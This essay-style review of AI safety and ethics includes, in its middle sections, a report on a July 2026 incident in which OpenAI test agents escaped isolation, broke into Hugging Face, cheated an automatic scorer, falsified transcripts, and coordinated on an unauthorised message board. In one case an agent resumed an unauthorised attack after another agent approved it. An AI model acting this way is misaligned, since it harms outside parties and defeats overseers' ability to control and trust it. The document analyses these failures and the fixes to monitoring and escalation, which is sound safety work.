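In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) ask why NASA launched even though some people there and at its contractors knew about the problem. A few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching below the rockets' design temperatures, but pressure at both NASA and the contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a degraded state as normal because nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. This account suggests different remedies. NASA could give engineers a protected way to object and real power over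 the launch decision, and investigate small irregularities even after successful flights.

A better seal prevents one kind of failure. The organisational changes could also prevent failures in other parts, if somebody notices a warning sign. NASA would need both, because giving engineers the right to object doesn't stop hot gas from leaking through a faulty seal.

### Six lessons from past disasters

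In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that a system can score well and still be unsafe. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into categories. The title alludes to Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which criticised carmakers for blaming crashes on drivers and roads. The paper draws six lessons from earlier disasters that Kroll and colleagues think AI developers have not learned.

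| Lesson | Past cases | How the problem appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger; the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where knowledge about maintenance was scattered | Developers treat good test scores as safety |
| Incentives favour growth and output | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers can't veto a release |
| Haste becomes permanent | Chernobyl; the submarine USS Scorpion, lost after a shortened overhaul | Companies release unfinished products and talk of a race |
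| Staff hide bad news | Silicon Valley Bank; Facebook | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe parts can form an unsafe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and certified models |
| Blame falls on the operator | Uber's self-driving car; Air France flight 447 | The person checking the AI takes the blame for its mistakes |

The bank's risk department ran a test that showed its bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and customers rushed to withdraw their money.

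Kroll and colleagues criticise most AI safety work for concentrating on components. They say that some of it, such as alignment and robustness research, makes models more reliable or sets stricter requirements for them, while some consists of audits and documents that nobody has shown to reduce risk. They don't dismiss technical work, but they argue that it cannot show that a system is safe without attention to how people will use the system and who controls it.

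Kroll and colleagues also cite the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues as an example of treating AI as so new that traditional ideas of safety no longer apply. This criticism is mostly unfair. The agenda did call the complexity of ML systems unfamiliar, but it also drew lessons from the Boeing 737 MAX and from nuclear close calls. A year later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* described safety as an emergent property of a sociotechnical system, meaning that safety depends on how the system's parts interact. Kroll and colleagues make the same claim and draw on some of the same safety research.

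The two papers differ more on safety culture. Hendrycks and Mazeika list it as a factor to improve, whereas Kroll and colleagues warn that a company can't install a culture the way it installs an operating system. Letting people raise concerns may change nothing unless the company has agreed in advance which concerns will stop the work.

Kroll and colleagues find a working example in the software industry. Engineers who keep large online services running often agree on an "error budget", the amount of failure allowed before new features must wait. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Leaders can usually override the limit, but they have to explain themselves afterwards. The arrangement works partly because failures cost the company money, so a company has less reason to accept such a limit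 when the harm falls on outsiders.

The six lessons make a good checklist, but they come from cases that investigators chose because they ended badly. Plenty of companies with tight deadlines and nervous staff never have a disaster, so to find out how much each factor matters, researchers would have to compare similar organisations that did and didn't have accidents. Kroll and colleagues point to research on organisations that stay safe despite unreliable equipment, but admit that few studies have tested whether practices such as better documentation make AI safer.

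### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 is a more direct test because OpenAI published an account of its own mistakes. The company was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in isolated environments, with some safeguards off so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

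OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to the models' behaviour, gaps in the company's safeguards and its slow response to warnings. The table lists these causes and the repairs OpenAI announced.

| Source of the problem | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Agents cheated, persisted at apparently impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted each other's goals | Train agents to stop safely and to distrust unauthorised instructions |
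| Configuration | The tests lacked protections that customers' versions have, and the isolation failed | Isolate tests more strictly and restrict internet access |
| Monitoring | Programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct were not running on these tests | Require them for tests of the most capable models that use software tools |
| Escalation | Early warnings didn't lead anyone to stop the tests in time | Set clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a test |

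The evidence about the models' behaviour is strong. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some earlier cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in these tests.

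The agents' search for ways to cheat also had organisational causes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, note that some tasks were impossible because the people who wrote the test had made mistakes. Agents given these tasks were usually the ones that started the search. OpenAI can train its models to give up sooner, and it can also stop giving them tasks with no solution.

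In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the same instructions and software as the customer versions. This favours the system view, because OpenAI did not retrain the models. But the experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them itself.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

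OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. Its two accounts give the following sequence:

1. **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
2. **27 June.** A security alarm went off. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test who were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.
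3. **5 July.** After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.
4. **19 July.** Another alarm led OpenAI to stop the tests. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day.

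Detection took much longer than disclosure. The alarm that led OpenAI to its agents came six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended, while OpenAI went public a day after connecting the agents to the break-in.

OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is probably optimistic, because the company improved the monitors knowing what had happened. The alarm of 27 June is another reason for doubt, because the people who received it found the right test and let it run. A better monitor might have shown them more clearly what was happening, but it couldn't have made them stop the test.

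Under a new rule, OpenAI expects people responding to the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Kroll and colleagues recommend this kind of advance agreement, which spares a junior employee from having to win an argument about whether to stop.

Of the six lessons, the one about underestimating risk fits these events best. Different teams had parts of the information, as at Three Mile Island, and nobody with enough authority put them together. The evidence for the other lessons is weaker. Testing resumed two days after responders found a serious compromise. OpenAI doesn't attribute that decision to a deadline, though it may look hasty. Neither account mentions anyone suppressing bad news.

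The incident is also a reason not to play down work on components. According to Kroll and colleagues, investigators at Chernobyl found no specific part that had failed, but in this incident the models plainly misbehaved, and better-behaved models would probably not have attacked anyone. Better monitoring or a decision to stop in June might also have prevented the break-in.

### What outsiders could check

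Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some others refused to take part. In an example OpenAI published, one agent stopped because it recognised that the action was unauthorised, then carried on after another agent gave it the go-ahead, an interaction that testing either agent alone would not have shown.

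The two reports disagree somewhat about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were searching for solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Neither report suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

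The outside investigators did not examine how OpenAI had handled its own investigation, whether its repairs would work, or the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. As a result, there is much better independent evidence about the agents' behaviour than about the company's. The public has to rely on OpenAI's word about the missed warnings of May and June. The company had little reason to invent evidence against itself, but it may have left out details that would make its managers look worse.

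The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. It wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. An inquiry limited to those questions would not explain why the staff on call let the test continue. Finding that out would take interviews and internal messages as well as records of what the agents did.

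### Similar incidents at other companies

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

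The models carried out the intrusions, but "misconfigured" implies that the people who set up the tests were partly at fault. If a tester tells an agent to attack a practice target and accidentally gives it access to a real one, the agent may be following its instructions. The failure at OpenAI was different, because some agents there recognised that they were going beyond their task and continued. Training an agent to check its target more carefully could help in Anthropic's case, but the more obvious fix would be to correct the set-up.

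At least three months passed between the earliest of these tests and Anthropic's announcement. If Anthropic didn't know about the break-ins for most of that time, it needs better monitoring. If it knew and waited, it needs a rule about when to tell the victims and the public.

Similar incidents at three companies make it less likely that one careless team was the cause. They don't show whether models or organisations are more to blame, because the companies train and test their models in similar ways.

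### Whether safety culture can survive competition

When the *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts appeared in 2022, a reader asked how a company could maintain a safety culture while its competitors spent everything on capabilities, and who would enforce it. The objection assumes that safety is mainly a burden on the company that invests in it, which isn't always true for accidents that also hurt the company. Suppose that stopping a test delays research by two days, and that ignoring a real alarm leads to a break-in that delays it by 60. If stopping would prevent the break-in, it reduces the expected delay whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1 in 30.

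OpenAI's losses in the summer of 2026 were of this kind. The company shut down the model responsible, paused some other training and moved staff to security work. A commercially minded manager who had foreseen these losses would have stopped the test in June.

But the calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face. A company that considers only its own losses will ignore some alarms it should answer, and competition makes this worse by raising the cost of each lost day. Kroll and colleagues accept this. They think companies can bind themselves where safety serves their long-term interests, and they want regulation where it doesn't. They also note that the nuclear and aviation industries changed after companies realised their survival depended on safety. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on goodwill, but it doesn't show that organisational measures are useless.

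### Machines that work against their operators

The same reader doubted that systems theory, developed for machines that humans build and run, would apply to a machine more intelligent than humans. A rubber seal may fail, but it doesn't look for a weakness in the rocket. If a plant has three independent barriers and each fails once in 100 emergencies, all three should fail together only once in a million emergencies. That figure is of little use if an agent is looking for a way past all three and can tell other agents what it finds.

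An agent may also interfere with the records that investigators need. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to disguise their actions to hide their cheating from the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two reports either refer to different records or disagree.

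Safety engineering has some ways of dealing with adversaries. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* defines a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, and it recommends giving each agent only the access it needs and dividing important powers among several agents. OpenAI similarly concludes from the break-in that its defences must be independent of one another and that it should expect models to attack them. These measures make sense against today's agents, which people did eventually catch. There is no comparable evidence about systems far more capable than their operators, and the objection is a good reason not to let strong defences replace work on the model's goals.

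The reader also worried that a misaligned AI might leave no second chance. Industries have often improved their safety rules only after people died, but nobody could learn from an accident that ended humanity. Hendrycks and Mazeika recognise this problem. Their extended formula divides risk by people's ability to cope with an accident, and they warn that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a powerful system.

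The usual advice for preventing accidents is to learn from near misses, as the safest organisations do. Kroll and colleagues recommend that AI companies investigate small irregularities and rehearse failures before they happen. OpenAI had a chance to do this between late May and early July, when its agents had broken the rules several times but had not yet got into Hugging Face's production systems. It fixed the weaknesses it had identified and restarted the tests without fully understanding what the agents had been doing.

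## Safety and ethics: one field or two

Good engineering and a well-run company can make an AI system do what its owner wants, but they don't determine what the owner ought to want or whether anyone outside the company should have a say. Hendrycks includes ethics in his textbook because people will still have to decide how to direct AI systems once they can make them safe.

On this view, ethics deals with questions that fall outside safety. Some researchers doubt that the two can be separated this way, because calling a system safe already means taking a position on contested values.

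### The value choice inside a safety setting

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes two reasons designers may not know how a system should behave. Under normative uncertainty, people have standards that the system hasn't learned yet but could learn by observing what they choose. Under normative indeterminacy, people have not agreed on a standard, so the system has none to learn. For example, if a city's residents disagree about whether police should scan faces in the street, observing them more closely will only give the system more detail about their disagreement.

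Dobbe and colleagues also borrow an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. Chang calls choices between such options hard choices, and they may matter a great deal. She was writing about choices made by one person, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups with different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political.

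An earlier version of the paper, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019), examines a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) loaded the service with public arrest photos and searched them for members of Congress. Rekognition falsely matched 28 members, a disproportionate 40% of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold for reporting a match lower than Amazon recommends for high-risk tasks.

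Both sides could be right about the facts and still disagree about safety. In a hypothetical case, police scan 10,000 passers-by, of whom 100 are wanted for a crime. With a low threshold, the system finds 90 of the wanted people and wrongly flags 200 others, while with a high threshold it finds 60 and wrongly flags 10. Raising the threshold spares 190 innocent people a police stop but lets 30 more wanted people walk past. No one can measure which setting is safer, because that depends on how bad each outcome is and who suffers it. Amazon takes a position on this question when it recommends a threshold, even if its engineers consider it a technical setting.

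Some of the disagreement would remain at any threshold. Amazon tested the service for customers it has contracts with, while the ACLU was asking what protection the public is owed. Some critics want governments to restrict face recognition so tightly that hardly anyone uses it, however accurate it becomes. Dobbe and colleagues compare this with the self-driving car company Waymo, which publishes regular safety reports. Waymo still angers residents of Phoenix, and fewer accidents wouldn't resolve their complaint that nobody asked whether they wanted to be part of a test.

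Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give affected people a way to object at every stage, and to keep open the option of not building the system. They acknowledge that including enough people can make it hard to reach a decision.

Dobbe and colleagues make a good case that safety specifications contain value choices, but this doesn't make safety and ethics one field. Engineers who decide how strong to make a bridge implicitly judge how much to spend on saving a life, yet bridge engineering remains a separate subject from moral philosophy. Some safety problems also involve much less dispute about values than others. OpenAI and Hugging Face agree that the break-in of July 2026 should not have happened, so engineers can work on preventing another one without resolving a moral disagreement first. Dobbe and colleagues go too far when they say that deliberation should be the goal of AI safety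 and not just a procedure for achieving it, because a city could consult everyone and still approve a system that fails dangerously.

### Rights and democracy

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, also argue that AI safety should cover a wider range of harms. When they wrote, the UK had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, and large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from current systems. Lazar and Nelson call the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and say that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers. They add that companies use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making advanced AI safe includes reducing the risks to those values.

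Accidents such as the Uber crash support the first part of this argument, which is about causes and remedies. The second part, about which harms belong to safety, needs a different justification. Somebody should work on the problem if technology damages people's rights, but that alone is not a reason to classify the work as safety.

A better reason to treat safety and ethics as one field is that some dangers threaten both democracy and humanity's future. Under gradual disempowerment, citizens lose influence over a government that no longer needs their taxes. That loss of democracy could also be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent. Researchers who study only elections or only AI systems would miss part of the process. But many rights violations have no such connection. An unfair loan decision, for example, can seriously harm an applicant without making human extinction more likely.

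### The case for separate names

*The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), published that March by Semafor's technology editor, collects arguments against the wider meaning. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, says that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans need different names, because it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk. He asks people to be more precise, and says that someone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

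Yudkowsky's two problems differ in many ways. The table compares unfair loans with an agent that deceives its owner, which is one way to lose control of AI.

| | Unfair loans | A deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Likely cause | Biased records of past lending | Training that rewarded deception |
| Experts | Statisticians, lawyers, people who know lending | Machine learning researchers, security engineers |
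| Test | Compare decisions across groups of applicants | Compare the agent's report with a log of its actions |
| Remedy | A new lending rule, a right of appeal, a law | Retraining, monitoring, restricted access |

The two tests also need different amounts of moral judgement. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, note that no system can satisfy all the usual definitions of fairness at once. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 in the first group and 50 in the second would repay it. A bank that could predict this perfectly would approve 80 and 50, making no mistakes but approving the two groups at different rates.

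To approve 65 people in each group, the bank would have to refuse 15 in the first who would repay and lend to 15 in the second who wouldn't. Everyone wrongly refused would then be in the first group. The bank could equalise both approvals and errors only by ignoring its predictions, for instance by lending to everyone. So it has to decide which inequality is acceptable before it can say whether its system passes the test. The test for a deceptive agent is simpler in this respect, because the agent either did what it reported or didn't.

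These differences are a strong argument for giving each problem its own name, but the same reasoning would also break up the narrow meaning of safety. Deceptive agents, engineered viruses and races between companies have different causes and call for different experts, tests and remedies. Yudkowsky's category groups them by how much harm they could do rather than by a shared method. That is a sensible basis for a category, and his phrase about AI not killing everyone describes it well.

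*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) concludes the opposite, that bias, misinformation and privacy belong with safety and that people should judge all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits. Yudkowsky could accept this rule and still put extinction first, since a project's merits depend partly on how much harm it might prevent.

The broad meaning of "safety" causes more trouble when the word describes a team or a budget. According to Albergotti, the US government's AI Safety Institute had a mandate that ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. If such an institute says it has doubled its spending on safety, the public can't tell which of these problems will get more attention. Albergotti compares this mandate to asking the US workplace safety regulator to also prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. He also worries that the broader meaning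 will make the whole subject partisan.

Yudkowsky suspects that researchers who study bias want to broaden the word to end efforts to prevent extinction. He calls this a guess, and the article contains little evidence for it beyond his remark that most of these researchers have been scornful of extinction risk.

### Who changed the meaning of "AI safety"

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied in the same article that nobody had broadened the term. In her account, academic researchers and then companies' trust and safety teams always defined AI safety broadly, until the UK's AI Safety Institute tried in 2023 to narrow it to technical problems with future systems. Albergotti, by contrast, says that for most of the past decade a small group used the term for catastrophic risks, and that people who worked on bias or surveillance considered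 themselves to be in separate fields.

Andrus and colleagues wrote before this dispute, and their history mostly supports Albergotti. They describe three separate research communities, each with its own central danger:

- **AI safety** grew out of fears that AI could escape human control, and its central danger is extinction.
- **Fair machine learning** grew out of research on bias in data, legal arguments about discrimination, and investigations such as ProPublica's study of software used in decisions about pretrial detention. Its central danger is inequality. It began to take shape at a conference workshop and has had its own conference since 2017.
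- **Human-in-the-loop autonomy**, which covers robots and other automated systems that work with people, grew out of robotics and control engineering. Its central danger is the physical accident.

But usage was less settled than this list suggests. In 2019, Dobbe and colleagues had described work on existential risk and work on fairness as two approaches within AI safety. Thomas Krendl Gilbert helped write that paper and also the 2021 paper that used the narrow meaning. The narrow meaning wasn't always limited to extinction either, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covered accidents with ordinary systems as well as advanced ones.

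Nelson's account fits government policy better than it fits research. According to Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, the 2022 Blueprint included harms such as discrimination and bias in its meaning of safety. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of a "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and vulnerable groups. The US government had therefore adopted a broad meaning of safety before the UK set up its institute, though Nelson herself was responsible for the main example, the Blueprint.

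Her word "always" is too strong, because the research communities had largely separate histories. Yudkowsky is right that the term broadened for people who had used it to mean catastrophic risk, but some academics were already using it more broadly. Neither side took the word from the other, and its history doesn't determine what it should mean now.

### The complaint from AI ethics

Some critics concerned with present harms don't want their work classed as safety at all. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), Brian J. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, points out that even Harris's broad definition kept policymaking anchored to "safe AI".

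*Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026) makes a more fundamental criticism. It draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as if he stood for all of humanity. It argues that the AI safety field does something similar when it decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as bias. One of its examples is Max Tegmark's reply to an interviewer who asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct, all these other issues cease to matter.

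Silva criticizes the research field and the policies of AI companies, but a similar complaint applies to Hendrycks's textbook, which has "ethics" in its title and leaves many present harms to other books. An author can reasonably leave out what others have covered, though the title could still mislead a student who expects an introduction to AI ethics.

Such a student would also miss much of how AI ethics works. The field grew out of investigations of systems in use. One investigation found that a health-care algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra help. The textbook's chapter on machine ethics discusses which idea of fairness an AI system should follow, a worthwhile question, but answering it doesn't teach students how to discover that a hospital's software is failing some of its patients.

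### What the two fields publish

To test the criticism, Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The models read only titles and abstracts. They identified 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook ethics, which had 1,213. The fields rely on noticeably different evidence:

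| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The contrast is real, but most ethics papers aren't field investigations either. About two thirds use automated scores, and only one in twenty draws on a system in use.

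Silva also reports that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and that no safety paper names Black communities. The first comparison exaggerates the difference because the classification rules did not count catastrophic risk by itself as harm to people. An abstract that warned only of human extinction would have counted as not mentioning harm to people. The rules also assigned most research on social bias in language models to ethics. Silva acknowledges the second problem and adds measures that don't depend on how papers were classified, such as where papers on race appear. More than half of the papers on race appear at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers.

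The figures are good evidence that safety researchers rarely study racial harm. They don't establish Silva's further claim that what the field calls a catastrophe depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is. The figures might be much the same if researchers ranked dangers only by the number of possible deaths.

Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count were mainly about controlling AI systems that might resist, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities or preventing biological attacks. Silva left out preprints and industry reports, where AI companies publish much of their work on these subjects, so the count misses some of this research. It still suggests that, contrary to the common picture of the field, conference papers on safety seldom study the catastrophes people cite to explain why the field matters.

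### How a search for "robust" finds robustness

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, had reached a related conclusion by reading papers. They worry that equating AI safety with existential risk puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons and creates resistance among people who doubt the predictions. To find out what safety researchers study, they proceeded as follows:

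1. They searched two large databases of published research, finishing on 1 November 2023.
2. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete".
3. They added papers by following references from 11 influential works, which gave 2,783 papers in all.
4. They removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give a clear need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use.
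5. They read and labelled the remaining 383.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that makes a model unreliable. Next came lack of monitoring and badly specified systems. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety continues the older tradition of engineering safety and that the field should welcome people with many motives.

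The result depends partly on the search. Statisticians and machine learning researchers use "robust" for methods that tolerate noise and outliers, so a search for that word will find many papers on such methods. The search had no terms for fairness, bias or privacy, so a paper on unfair lending would appear only if it also used one of the chosen words. The review can therefore show that safety research is broad, but not how much of AI ethics belongs to it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, a limit they acknowledge.

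The review is also partly out of date. By Silva's count, 85% of the conference papers on safety from 2020 to 2025 appeared in 2024 or 2025, after its search ended. The share of work on noisy data may well have fallen since then, as more researchers turned to language models.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, asked whether the same people work in both fields. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. Each paper got a score:

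safety score = safety keywords matched / all keywords matched.

A paper with only safety keywords scores 1 and counts as pure safety, and one with only ethics keywords scores 0 and counts as pure ethics. A paper with two safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores two thirds and counts as mixed. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed.

Their main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration across the fields counts against both groups' figures but only once in the total. For every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, these percentages imply about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 across the fields, so 177 of 213, or 83%, stay within one field. With random pairing, about half would stay within one field, so the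 preference for colleagues in the same field is strong.

This calculation does not allow for mixed authors, who have used keywords from both fields and made up 51% of authors with at least two papers. If the published percentages exclude mixed authors or assign them to one field, the fields look more separate than they are.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps through shared co-authors separate one researcher from another. Within five steps, they could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the field labels were random. They take this as a sign of a divide. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. The two fields are connected through relatively few people, with the best-connected 1% of authors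 lying on 58% of the shortest routes between them. The figure was still 53% after Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, so most of this concentration comes from how researchers collaborate in general.

The keywords affect these results in two ways. First, the two fields often use different words for similar work, so a score based on vocabulary can assign two similar papers to different fields. Roytburg and Miller note that ethics researchers talk about transparency and safety researchers about interpretability when both want to understand an opaque model. Second, the safety keywords are broad. Roytburg and Miller drew them from several surveys and from Hendrycks's textbook, so the study partly adopts the disputed wide definition of safety.

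Silva reclassified papers that appeared in both studies and kept 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27% of their safety papers as safety. Silva classified most of the other safety papers as work on reliability or on machine learning in general. Researchers evidently agree much more on what counts as ethics than on what counts as safety, so any claim about the size of the safety field needs to define safety.

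### Where the methods overlap

The two fields overlap most clearly where safety measures themselves cause unfair harm. Silva found papers showing that toxic-language filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. The researchers had published this work as ethics, although it describes defects in safety tools.

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages in a dialect that 90% of users write, and 6% in a dialect that the other 10% write. Its overall error rate is 2.4%, which might satisfy a safety team. An ethics researcher who checks each dialect separately will find that the filter is three times as likely to block a harmless message in the second. Both need messages that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. The ethics researcher also breaks the results down by group, and the safety team needs that breakdown too if it wants to know where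 its filter fails.

Other problems could share methods even though researchers seldom combine them now:

| Problem in safety | Problem in ethics | Method they could share |
|---|---|---|
| Does an agent know that its report is false? | Does a lending model use postcodes as a stand-in for race? | Examining the model's internals |
| Can disguised requests get past a model's safeguards? | Does the model treat groups differently when users disguise their requests? | A joint test of attacks and fairness |
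| How much risk of disaster is acceptable? | Which definition of fairness should a bank use? | Consulting the people affected |

Roytburg and Miller propose something close to each of these. The last may be the hardest to put into practice. A workshop report from Stanford Ethics in Society notes that community advocacy groups are missing from much work on AI safety, and that what their role should be is still unclear. Consultation is also more useful for some decisions than others. It can show whether residents would accept more police stops in return for more arrests, but not whether an agent can escape from its test environment.

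Other problems have little in common beyond the claim that solving them would make AI safe. Paying data labellers more won't help contain an agent that attacks other computers, and testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons won't reduce a data centre's electricity use. Specialists in these subjects have little to gain from joining a single field, so Aguirre's advice to name the particular problem suits them.

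## Whether the widening draws effort from technical alignment

Naming each problem separately would clear up some confusion, but researchers would still have to choose which to work on. Some people fear that alignment research will suffer when safety also includes organisations, markets and government. This could happen in four ways. The word "safety" could lose its meaning, so nobody can tell who is working on what. Standards could loosen until ordinary research passes for safety research. People and money could move to other problems. Or, if powerful AI arrives soon, researchers could spend the remaining time trying to change institutions that take too long to change.

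### How the words changed

David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, dates the broadening of "AI safety" to about 2015. He says people who worried about human extinction adopted the term to make their concern more respectable, and widened it to include ordinary problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. He gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example and thinks the effort partly worked. Hendrycks reasoned similarly when he kept existential risk implicit in the 2021 agenda.

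The broader term then stopped identifying the people who had promoted it. When Krueger became a founding research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, the other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher. Krueger says people had popularised "existential safety" to fight this dilution. In May 2020, he and Andrew Critch used it in the title of a report that relates 29 research directions to existential risk, according to CHAI's *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020). That November, Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) defined AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. It kept "AI safety" for avoiding risks in general, including car crashes.

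This history weakens the charge that Hendrycks diluted the term "AI safety". The term had already expanded by 2021, and the people who expanded it wanted to draw more attention to extinction. A narrow term might not have stayed narrow either. Krueger wrote in 2021 that "alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and was more specific to existential risk. More recently, a researcher who considered safety crazy told him that they worked on alignment instead.

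In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explains how this happened. The language model GPT-3 could translate a fruit's name into French if a user typed a list of fruits with their French names and left the last French name blank, but it didn't follow instructions. Alignment training taught such models to act as though they wanted to follow instructions, which made them convenient products. Researchers then began to use "alignment" more loosely to mean getting a model to do what people want, which a model can also fail to do because it lacks the ability.

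Krueger warns that the word "alignment" now gives people false comfort. A developer that calls its model aligned usually means that the model seems aligned, not that there is convincing evidence that it is. The developer may also mean only that the model is a tool that follows instructions, while the harder problem is building an agent that people could trust with real power. Researchers who equate solving alignment with preventing catastrophe ignore other dangers, such as a coup by people whose AI systems obey them. Krueger doesn't measure how often these confusions mislead people. But researchers can check whether more capable models score better on alignment tests, as they should if the tests reward ability.

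### What safety tests measure

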